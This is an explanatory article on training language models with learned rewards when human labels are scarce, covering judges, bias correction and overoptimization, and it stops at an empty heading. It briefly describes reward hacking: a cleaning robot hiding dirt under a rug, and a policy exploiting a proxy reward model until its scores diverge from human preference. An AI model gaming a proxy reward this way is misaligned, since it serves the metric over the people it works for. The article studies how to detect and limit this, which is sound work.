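# Reward learning when human labels are a tiny fraction of the training signal

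## What it means for human labels to be a small share of the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and is adjusted so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In chess, the reward can be the result of the game. There is no such ready-made number for the quality of a summary or the helpfulness of an answer to a medical question, so developers of language models ask people to judge a sample of outputs, train a model to predict those judgments, and use its predictions as the reward. This is called reward learning. People may supply tens of thousands of judgments, while the model trained on them scores millions of outputs.

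*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) presented reward learning as a research direction for AI alignment, the problem of building agents that act as their users intend. It proposed learning a reward function from users' feedback, then training an agent on that function. The difficulty is that the agent trains on the learned function and hardly ever on a user's judgment of its work.

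### From comparisons to a reward

The model being trained is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible output. Asked for the capital of Australia, a policy might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.15, and spread the rest over other replies. A *human label* is one judgment by a person, usually about which of two outputs is better. A *reward model* is trained on human labels to score any output.

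The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. When A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

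The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to the score of every reply to a prompt would not change any prediction. A score therefore means nothing by itself, and a reward model can rank two bad answers correctly without indicating that both are bad.

The policy then trains on these scores, which makes them its *proxy reward*. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as a widely used training method. In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Each response's score, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, determines how much more or less likely training makes that response. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and so do scores of 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01. A reward model's tiny, possibly meaningless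 distinctions between near-equal responses can therefore change the policy as much as large ones do.

Developers usually also limit how far the policy may move from its starting model, to avoid overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while a better measure of quality falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this limit as one of three parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), along with collecting preferences and training the reward model. Developers measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its original one. Suppose the starting model gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is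 about 0.64. The divergence adds up across the words of a response, so slight shifts at each word can produce a large total over a long response. Developers may subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, or stop training when it reaches a set value, called the *divergence budget*.

### The label fraction

The *label fraction* is the number of human labels divided by the number of all reward values used in training. In an invented example, a team collects 20,000 human comparisons and trains a reward model on them. The team then trains a policy for 10,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. The reward model scores every response, which makes 10,000 × 64 × 16 = 10.24 million scores. The label fraction is about 0.2%, or one human label for every 512 scores.

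Human labels are a small share of the reward mostly because of their cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prices a human comparison at $2 to $5 and a language model's judgment at about a tenth of that. The 20,000 human comparisons would therefore cost between $40,000 and $100,000. A human label for each of the 10.24 million scores would cost at least $20 million, and people would have to finish about a thousand judgments before every update of the policy.

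The fraction alone is weak evidence of whether the reward is any good. If the team trains for 20,000 steps instead of 10,000, the fraction halves and the policy is optimized harder against the reward model, but the reward model itself stays the same. A run with 200 labels and 102,400 scores also has a fraction of 0.2%, and few people would trust a reward model trained on 200 comparisons. The absolute number of labels matters, and even 20,000 is small in one sense, because a choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. All 20,000 together hold no more than 2,500 bytes, roughly a page of plain text. Reward models work at all because they start as trained language models, and the labels mostly select among distinctions the model can already draw. This gives some reason to expect that small label sets can work, but it also raises the question of which distinctions the labels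 have selected.

It also matters which outputs are labeled. *Coverage* is how well the labeled outputs represent those that the trained policy produces. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that coverage is hard to maintain because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 word pieces, the size that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses for its V4 models, there are more than 10^510 possible responses of 100 pieces, and no label set covers a noticeable part of that space. This matters because training moves the policy steadily away from the labeled outputs, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Pan and colleagues add that even small changes of wording produce inputs that the reward model was probably never trained on, which helps explain why scores can shift when the substance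 does not.

To control label quality, the same guide recommends having three people label each pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one split is only 67% agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. It removes careless labels, but it also removes pairs on which people really disagree, and a reward model trained on the rest may be far too confident about such pairs. The guide calls 68 to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons good and warns that higher figures often come from fitting quirks of the annotation. A reward model that is good by this standard therefore gets at least a quarter of the comparisons wrong, even before a policy starts to exploit it.

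### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a general version of this problem in his 2016 essay *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. An agent acts in many episodes and its performance counts in all of them, but it can observe its reward in only a small fraction. In the random-label version, the episodes with observed rewards are chosen at random. In the active version, the agent requests the reward for the episodes it would learn most from, and the aim is to limit both requests and training time. An agent could learn slowly from the labeled episodes alone. The challenge is to use the unlabeled ones to learn almost as quickly and reliably as if every episode had a label.

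This problem is relevant to AI safety when the reward is accurate but takes a lot of human effort to obtain. Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is a person's verdict after a long inspection. Nobody can inspect every room after every attempt, so the robot needs signals that are easier to get, such as the owner's answer to a quick question or the amount of visible dirt. A robot trained only on visible dirt would do well by sweeping the dirt under the rug. But if success depends on the verdict the inspector would give in every room, inspected or not, hiding the dirt earns no reward and makes visible dirt a less reliable signal. The robot therefore has to learn to use visible dirt as a substitute for the verdict and to recognize when the two disagree.

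Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, formalized the idea but divided the problem somewhat differently. Their agent can measure its reward without limit in a small set of environments, and must then succeed in a much larger set where it has no reward. A car might learn on closed courses and then have to drive on highways. Their method first trains a policy where the reward is available. It then uses that policy's behavior as a demonstration, and alternates between inferring a reward that would explain the demonstration and improving a new policy in the unlabeled environments. On simulated control tasks, this worked better than training only where rewards were available. It also worked better than the more obvious approach of fitting a model to the known rewards and training on its predictions, which is closer to how language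 models are trained today.

Finn and colleagues assume that labeled and unlabeled environments come from the same distribution. Christiano's random-label version does something similar for behavior, because the labels keep coming from what the agent currently does. In the invented case, the team could have collected its 20,000 comparisons at a rate of two per training step. Two comparisons provide little information about one step, but the full set would have covered the policy's behavior as it changed. A team that collects every comparison before training has the same label fraction without this protection, so the timing of the labels matters more than the 0.2% figure. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), later trained agents with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

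### Where the other rewards come from

The simplest source for the remaining 99.8% of the reward is the reward model already described, a language model modified to output one number. Everything it learns about quality after pretraining comes from the human labels.

A *judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, usually after writing out an analysis. Developers can also train a judge on human labels, as NVIDIA did for the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Its judge receives a conversation and two responses, then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. In training, the judge lost one point of reward for each point of error in any of the three numbers, and ten points for a badly formatted answer. A judge that gave 4, 3 and 3 where the labels were 5, 2 and 2 would receive −3. Developers can further steer such a judge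 with written principles. They can then change the reward on safety questions, for example, by editing a page of text, with no new labels, but whether the judge applies the principles as people would has to be tested separately.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a judge applies to an output. If a response to a legal question meets seven of ten criteria, its reward might be 0.7. An expert can write the rubric, or a language model can derive one from an expert's answer, which adds another step between human judgment and the policy. A rubric makes the standard visible, but it omits whatever its writer did not think of, and the judge can misread the criteria it does include.

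A reward can be computed from the model's own statistics without human judgment at the moment of scoring. Suppose a policy answers an arithmetic question 16 times and 11 answers agree. Training can reward those 11 for agreeing, or reward answers that the policy gives a high probability. This helps when agreement goes with correctness, but if the most common answer is wrong, training makes the error more common. Yang and colleagues state that a high probability under the policy does not establish that an answer is correct.

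All four sources differ from rewards based on a program's checks. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, or run submitted code against tests, without needing a model to predict a person's judgment. These rewards can also fail, for instance when code passes incomplete tests without solving the problem, but they do not extrapolate human labels. People still write the solutions and tests, and Yang and colleagues class a reference answer written for each task as direct human supervision. The distinction is not always clear in practice. For one stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used tests to check code but a language-model judge to check answers in mathematics and science.

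Checked rewards also complicate the label fraction. If programs supplied half of the 10.24 million rewards in the invented case, the fraction over all rewards would still be about 0.2%, but there would be 256 learned scores per human label instead of 512. When a run uses both kinds of reward, it seems better to count the learned ones separately.

### What laboratories report

NVIDIA and DeepSeek, which both release model weights publicly, have described their recent training in some detail. Laboratories that publish less may have made different choices.

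For Nemotron 3 Nano's RLHF stage, NVIDIA used 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, so each step required 2,048 rewards. Comparing all pairs would take 120 comparisons per prompt. NVIDIA instead arranged the 16 responses in a circle and had the judge compare each one only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons. The judge therefore saw each response twice, once in first position and once in second, and the response's basic reward was the average of its two scores. NVIDIA trained the judge on synthetic safety examples, part of a public collection of chatbot comparisons, and a public set of human preferences called HelpSteer3. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), another NVIDIA document, reports that HelpSteer3 holds about 40,000 comparisons. At 2,048 rewards per step, the judge has produced more rewards than that after 20 steps. The human preferences came from existing data sets, so how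 well they covered Nemotron 3 Nano's responses during training depended on how closely it resembled the models that people had compared earlier.

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports using 82,000 preference pairs for its reward model. HelpSteer3 and its predecessor account for 50,000 of them, and the rest include pairs that NVIDIA generated with language models. Human comparisons therefore seem to number in the tens of thousands, at least for this developer.

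Meanwhile, the number of scores has grown. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA doubled the batch to 4,096 responses per step and trained across 21 task environments, many of them with checkable answers. It used HelpSteer3, chatbot comparisons and some newly collected human preferences to train a judge that follows written principles, then used the judge throughout that stage and in a final stage of RLHF alone. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) used a batch of 8,192, with each response scored by either a program or a reward model, depending on the task. The models differ in size and task mixture, so this is not a controlled comparison, but human labeling has clearly not had to keep pace with the number of rewards.

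*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training without a conventional reward model. For tasks that programs cannot check, the policy judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek describes the human contribution as "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" and reports that this arrangement improves performance. The argument for it is that a model that can reason well about a task should also be able to reason well about answers to it. However, when one network both writes and grades, the same misconception can affect the answer and the grade, so high scores are poor evidence that the misconception is absent.

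People still shape the reward even when they supply few labels. During Nemotron 3 Nano's training, responses kept getting longer, mostly in reasoning that the judge never received, so NVIDIA's engineers added reward terms that favored shorter ones. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. A count of labels omits this human decision about what to reward, and it also omits the expert labor of building the tasks in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). The benefits of building tasks can be as uneven as those of labeling. After training, the pass rate on a benchmark of office tasks rose from 10% to 33% in human resources but only from 20% to 25% in customer support, where the confidence interval includes zero gain.

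### What to ask of such a reward

Someone who has to rely on a mostly model-made reward can ask four things of it.

- Is it accurate on the outputs the policy reaches? A reward model's accuracy on outputs from the starting model may be no guide to its accuracy after thousands of training steps.
- Does it come with a usable estimate of its own limits? Part of the doubt about a score is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more labels would remove. The rest reflects noise or real disagreement among people, and a developer who cannot separate the two will not know where another label would help.
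- Is there a known safe amount of optimization? An imperfect reward can still improve a policy if training stops early enough. That is of practical use only if somebody can find the stopping point without the millions of human judgments that were too expensive in the first place.
- Can anyone check the result independently? The direct way is an *audit set*, human labels kept out of training and used only for checking. Every label in it is one that the reward model did not get to learn from, and with 20,000 labels in all, that is a real price.

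## Extending a small labeled set with model-made labels

A team that cannot pay for more human comparisons can use a model as a judge to label more pairs far more cheaply. Random errors in the judge's labels largely cancel out over many comparisons, but systematic errors do not, so more labels only make a biased estimate more precise. When the judge is biased, how the team uses its few human labels can matter more than how many model-made labels it buys.

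### Replacing human labels, or pooling the two kinds

The simplest approach is to use no human labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained one reward model on human comparisons and another on a large language model's labels for the same pairs, then trained a policy with each reward model. The language model labeled every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because the order could affect its choice.

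Human raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and preferred the RLHF policy's 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and in a direct comparison each policy won half the time. Raters found 88% of RLAIF's replies harmless, against 76% of RLHF's. Because people did the final ratings, these results are stronger evidence that model-made labels can replace human ones than a comparison scored by another model would be.

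They also trained on both kinds of label together and found no improvement over human labels alone. Pooling may fail to help because every label counts equally, so a much larger set of judge labels outweighs the human ones. Suppose people prefer response A in 50% of cases and a judge picks it in 60%. A pool of 500 human labels and 20,000 judge labels favors A 59.8% of the time, and adding another 100,000 judge labels would bring the figure even closer to 60%.

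### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and synthetic labels, but the same money buys far more synthetic ones. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, therefore gave each source the same budget. They priced a human comparison at $1.30, a low estimate based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. A synthetic comparison cost about 1 cent for helpful conversation and 2 cents for summarization. For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 synthetic ones.

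An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and both responses for the synthetic data, and a 32-billion-parameter judge chose between the responses. The judge voted 32 times on each pair, which used nearly all the compute. Repeated voting reduces random inconsistency but not a bias that all 32 votes share.

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on the preferred responses and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured each model's win rate, which is how often its response beat a reference response. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the data stopped helping. For Olmo, one of the three models, the win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of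 responses that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

By contrast, models trained on human preferences from HelpSteer3 were still close to their untrained state at $1,000, or 769 comparisons. At $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, two of the three overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but human data had still not matched synthetic data on summarization. Small amounts of human data could also make a model worse. The model Qwen won 41% of summarization comparisons before training and 20% after training on 230 human preferences, and it needed about 6,000 to return to its starting win rate.

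The mixtures had a total budget of $13,000, with 95 to 99% spent on human comparisons. Synthetic pairs were so cheap that even the 99% mixture for helpfulness contained about 12,700 of them, alongside 9,900 human pairs. Nearly every mixture did worse than the better of the two pure sources. For Llama on summarization, the mixtures won 52 to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but dilution alone should give a result between the two. The summaries from mixed training were also far shorter than those from either pure source, which suggests that the two data sets trained the model toward incompatible styles.

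The evaluator in all these comparisons was itself a language model, so any preference it shared with the labeling judge would favor the synthetic data. The two models come from different developers, which reduces but does not eliminate this risk. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task. The evaluator agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% on summarization, about as often as they agreed with each other. With only 50 comparisons, each of these figures could be off by about 12 percentage points.

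The finding that synthetic data gives more improvement per dollar at small budgets seems fairly safe because the gap is so large. The gap would be even larger at the guide to agentic AI's price of $2 to $5 per human comparison. The height of the plateau is less certain because it comes from one small generator and one judge. Human data can also be unreliable. Models trained on one set of preferences inferred from Reddit votes performed worse than they had before training.

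### Residual correction

Pooling treats human and judge labels as interchangeable, whereas residual correction uses the judge to produce most of the labels and the human labels to measure the judge's bias. Statisticians call residual correction "prediction-powered inference", a name that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Suppose the team wants to know how often people prefer response A across a large population of pairs. Let Z be 1 if a person prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 if the judge picks A and 0 otherwise. The judge labels N pairs. People label a separate random sample of n pairs, and the judge labels those as well. The estimate is

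(average of f over the N pairs) − (average of f − Z over the n human-labeled pairs)

If the judge picks A in 60% of the N pairs, and picks A 10 points more often than people do on the human-labeled pairs, the estimate is 60% minus 10 points, or 50%. Its expected value is E[f] − E[f] + E[Z]. The judge's average, E[f], cancels and leaves people's true average, E[Z], so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is.

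This works only if the human-labeled pairs are a random sample of the population that the judge labels and the judge has not learned from them. A reward model usually fits its own training comparisons better than new ones, so measuring its bias on them would give too small an estimate. A team that trains its reward model on all 20,000 of its human comparisons has none left to correct it.

Because the two samples are independent, their variances add:

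variance = Var(f − Z)/n + Var(f)/N

More judge labels shrink the part divided by N toward zero but do not change the part divided by n. The method helps when the residual f − Z varies less than Z.

Suppose there are 500 human labels, people split evenly between A and B, and a judge agrees with them 80% of the time. If the judge's errors are symmetric, the residual (the human label minus the judge's) is 0 in 80% of cases, +1 in 10% and −1 in 10%. Its variance is therefore 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the human labels. With unlimited judge labels, the corrected estimate has a variance of 0.20/500, which would take 625 human labels to match without the judge. With 20,000 judge labels, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 606 human labels, and its standard error is 2.0 percentage points, down from 2.2 with the 500 human labels alone.

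That is a modest gain for so many extra labels. The main benefit comes when the judge is biased. Suppose it still agrees with people 80% of the time, but wrongly favors A in 15% of cases and B in only 5%. Its average is then 10 points too high, and collecting more judge labels won't reveal the error. The 500 human labels measure the bias with a standard error of about 2 points.

A weak judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than one from human labels alone. In the symmetric case, this happens when agreement falls below 75%. A refinement called PPI++ avoids the problem by multiplying the judge's labels by a factor between 0 and 1 in both parts of the estimate. In the example, the best factor is 0.6, which makes the estimate from 500 human labels as precise as one from 781 human labels alone. The table gives the same calculation for other judges, assuming an even split, symmetric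 errors and unlimited judge labels.

| Judge's agreement with people | Residual variance | What 500 human labels are worth | With the best scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 313 | 521 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 417 | 595 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 625 | 781 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1,250 | 1,389 |

Precision depends on n and the judge's quality, and hardly at all on the label fraction once N is large, but n cannot fall to zero. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which a team can buy either true labels or cheaper human verdicts on which of two model-made labels is closer to the truth. They found that buying a mixture can be best, depending on the prices and on how informative the verdicts are. With no true labels, or a negligible proportion, the estimate does not converge to the right answer however much other data the team collects.

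### Putting the correction into a training loss

A policy is trained on a signal for each response, so correcting the judge's average error is not enough. A team may know that the judge picks A 10 percentage points too often without knowing which pairs it gets wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the correction to the loss that DPO minimizes, in a method called Debiased DPO.

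DPO uses the policy itself as a reward model. The score of a response is β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, where β is a constant the developer chooses. The margin m between two responses is the difference between their scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a predicted preference. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made response A ten times as likely and response B a tenth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46, which gives a predicted probability of 61% that a person would choose A. The loss is the same logarithmic penalty that trains a reward model. The comparisons are the whole training signal, so the human share is the fraction of comparisons that people labeled.

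The corrected loss has the same form as the corrected average:

(average loss on the N judge-labeled pairs) − (weighted average, over the n human-labeled pairs, of the loss with the judge's label minus the loss with the human label)

When the judge and the person choose the same response, the two losses are equal and the pair contributes nothing to the correction. When they disagree, the losses differ by exactly m, measured in favor of the person's choice, so training can lower the total loss by raising m on the disputed pairs. This incentive fades in ordinary DPO once the policy ranks a pair confidently, but it stays constant in the correction. A policy flexible enough to memorize the disputed pairs could therefore, in principle, keep lowering the loss on them without learning anything general.

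The weights correct for human labels that come from another source, such as a public data set of another model's responses. Each pair's weight is the probability that the team's own generator would write its two responses, divided by the probability that the original generator would. If the team's model is three times as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. This restores the random-sample condition in theory, but the ratios become extreme for long texts. If the team's model gives each of 200 word pieces a probability 2% higher, the ratio for that response is about 52. A pair of such responses gets a weight of about 2,750, so a few pairs can dominate the correction.

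Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the best possible policy. The bound is proportional to

(1/βε) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)]

Here ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and v measures how flexible the class of policies is. The constant ε is a lower limit on the weights and on the probability that the starting model gives to any response. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that some policy in the class can express the true reward, that rewards are bounded, and that v is finite.

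The bound gives no useful number for a language model. There are more than 10^510 possible responses of 100 word pieces, so ε can be no larger than 10^−510, and the bound divides by ε. The flexibility v of a network with billions of parameters is probably also much larger than n. The form of the bound still shows that a better judge reduces the number of human labels needed, that errors in the weights matter less when the judge rarely disagrees with people, and that the human labels limit the accuracy once N is large.

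Most of the experiments were simulations. Xia and colleagues took data sets with reliable labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor judge, and restored the true label for 20% of the pairs. They also ran one test in which a small language model served as the judge and a larger one stood in for the human. The two models agreed 62% of the time. The table gives win rates in percent, as scored by other models.

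| Task | DPO on the plain mixture | Debiased DPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summarization | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, with a small model as judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The correction clearly beat plain mixing, but random flips are an easy kind of error because they weaken the signal without biasing it in any wrong direction. The comparison also lacks a policy trained on the 20% of true labels alone. At 60% agreement, human labels alone would estimate an average more precisely than the unscaled correction, so including that policy could have changed the conclusion.

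Xia and colleagues offer a second method for policies that generate new responses as they train. It continually reweights the human-labeled pairs toward the responses the current policy generates, and clips the weights to a fixed range. On summarization, this raised the win rate from 66% with plain mixing to 72%, while using true labels throughout gave 85%. The correction recovered about 30% of the gap, compared with about 90% for Debiased DPO on fixed data. The two experiments used different evaluators and sources of "human" labels, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the bias is harder to measure with old labels when the policy keeps changing.

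Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, applied nearly the same correction to image-generating models and included the missing comparison. They assumed that the human-labeled pairs were a random sample of the whole set, so every pair could have the same weight. They trained two image models on 1,250 human labels and 3,750 labels from a judge that agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, then scored the results with PickScore, an automatic predictor of human preference. For the larger model, the score was 22.57 with human labels alone, 22.61 with plain mixing, 22.83 with the correction, and 22.84 with human labels for all 5,000 pairs. On another data set the differences were much smaller, and for one model plain mixing scored slightly higher than the correction.

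Pham and colleagues also held the number of human labels at about 1,200 while adding more judge labels. With plain mixing, the smaller model's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 judge labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With the correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The correction kept its advantage even when people had labeled only about 1.2% of the pairs.

The theory doesn't easily explain why the smaller model improved with a judge that agreed with people only half the time, which is no better than chance. The model scored 21.90, compared with 21.76 from human labels alone. Such a judge adds no information, so some of the benefit must come from something else. The larger model gained nothing from the same judge, as expected.

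Pham and colleagues also show that their loss is equivalent to changing the targets. A judge-labeled pair keeps the judge's label as its target. For a human-labeled pair, the correction (the human label minus the judge's) is multiplied by the ratio of all pairs to human-labeled pairs, then added to the judge's label. With a quarter of the pairs labeled by people, the factor is 4, so if the judge chose 0 and the person chose 1, the target is 4. If people had labeled only one pair in 512, the target would be 512. The correction would still be right on average, but one careless human label could move training as much as hundreds of judge labels. I expect the method to become fragile well before that point, and neither team tested a share that low.

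### Spreading labels to similar cases

A team can also extend its labels without an outside judge by assuming that similar responses to similar questions deserve similar rewards. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward predictor on this assumption. The starting policy answers each labeled question several times, and the known answer shows which attempts are correct. The method stores every question, chain of reasoning and answer as a point in a graph, and links each question to the seven most similar ones. A small neural network learns to predict correctness from these links. When the policy trains, labeled questions supply true rewards, and the neural network predicts a reward of 0 or 1 for the rest.

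Luo and colleagues trained a policy with 3 billion parameters using labels for 20% of the questions plus predicted rewards. It averaged 77.02 on ten benchmarks of mathematics, question answering and code, compared with 79.12 under full supervision. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 68.10, compared with 70.47. They describe these results as about 97% of fully supervised performance, but training on the labeled 20% alone already gave 75.67 for the larger policy and 62.72 for the smaller one. Adding the predicted rewards closed 39% of the remaining gap to full supervision for the larger policy and 69% for the smaller one.

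Nearly all these labels came from checkable answers. In the one test with human preferences, the policy had to pick the response that a person had preferred. Its accuracy was 57.3% with the labeled questions alone, 59.0% with model-made labels added, and 63.0% with full supervision. The gain from adding model-made labels was seven or eight more correct choices on 450 test questions.

Luo and colleagues then corrupted the predicted rewards for the smaller policy, leaving the true ones intact. Flipping 30% of the predictions at random lowered its score by 0.72 points, and flipping half lowered it by 1.01. Flipping 70% lowered it by 10 points and flipping 90% by 21, because most of the predictions were then wrong.

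Flipping a predicted reward with a probability of 50% leaves it with no information, yet the policy still scored 67.09, compared with 62.72 from the labeled questions alone. The method therefore kept about four fifths of its gain without anything the predictor had learned. Luo and colleagues credit the true rewards and the averaging within each group of responses. These may explain why the noise did little harm, but not why training on the unlabeled questions with random rewards beat leaving them out. If both runs took the same 410 steps, the run with only labeled questions went through each of them about 47 times, compared with 9 times for the full set, so it may have scored lower because it overfitted.

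The test is weak evidence that a policy can tolerate a flawed reward model, because random flips have no pattern for the policy to learn. A reward that consistently favors, say, confident wrong answers does have such a pattern, but Luo and colleagues did not study systematic errors of this kind.

### Biases that people may share

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that developers cannot remove a suspected bias from a judge by estimating it from the judge's comparisons, without human labels. The bias they most often suspect is a preference for long answers. To try to remove it, they add a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the judge's choice depends on the difference in quality plus c times the difference in length, and estimate c from the judge's comparisons.

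Suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one 73% of the time, a lead of 1 in log-odds. The long answer may be better by 1 with no length bias, equally good with a bias of 1, or worse by 1 with a bias of 2. All three predict the same choices. The same holds for any number of answers, because raising every long answer's quality by some amount and lowering the length bias by the same amount changes no prediction. Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, and the data still contained no information about the length bias. By contrast, a developer can measure a preference for whichever answer comes first by swapping the order.

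Software will still return a value for c, but that value comes from an assumption built into the estimate, usually that length and quality are unrelated. The correction helps when that assumption is true. Xu and colleagues wrote answers whose padding was unrelated to their accuracy. With the correction, the rankings from five inexpensive judges found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the five best answers.

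Correcting for length removes real quality when people value what the longer answers contain. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, people tended to score longer summaries higher. After the correction, 43% of the best summaries were found, down from 52%. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers, the share fell from 58% to 52%, although the rankings there came from GPT-4, which may itself favor detail.

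Showing the judge a short and a long version of the same content measures c, how much the judge rewards length, because the quality cancels out. People still have to decide whether the longer version is better. As a more direct check, Xu and colleagues propose collecting a few trusted comparisons and applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, the check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the error rate could still be as high as 6%. The check approved useful corrections only 34% of the time with 10 trusted comparisons and 59% with 40.

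## Deciding how hard to optimize against the learned reward

Correcting biased labels improves a reward model, but some errors remain, and they matter more the longer a policy trains on the scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that as a policy trained harder against a learned reward, people first liked its summaries more and then less, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall with rubric rewards. A team with a small set of labels therefore has to decide when to stop training.

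### Overoptimization curves

Finding the turning point directly takes a lot of human labeling, because people have to judge the policy's output at many stages of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward, which labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the policy's score under both that model and the gold reward.

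They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-N sampling, in which the policy itself stays the same but writes N responses, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N means harder optimization, and the resulting KL divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, two curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

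best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both depend on the reward model. If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-N peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, or choosing among about 147 responses. At a divergence of 16, the gold reward is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

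One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With N = 10, the reward model scored "A sponge" highest. With N = 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 versus 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 versus 0.48).

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could go further before the gold reward fell. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the curve used for reinforcement learning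 also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

Training reward models on more comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times did not. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β change with the number of comparisons, so a team could not use their curves to work out how much optimization 20,000 labels would support.

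### A ceiling set by the number of labels

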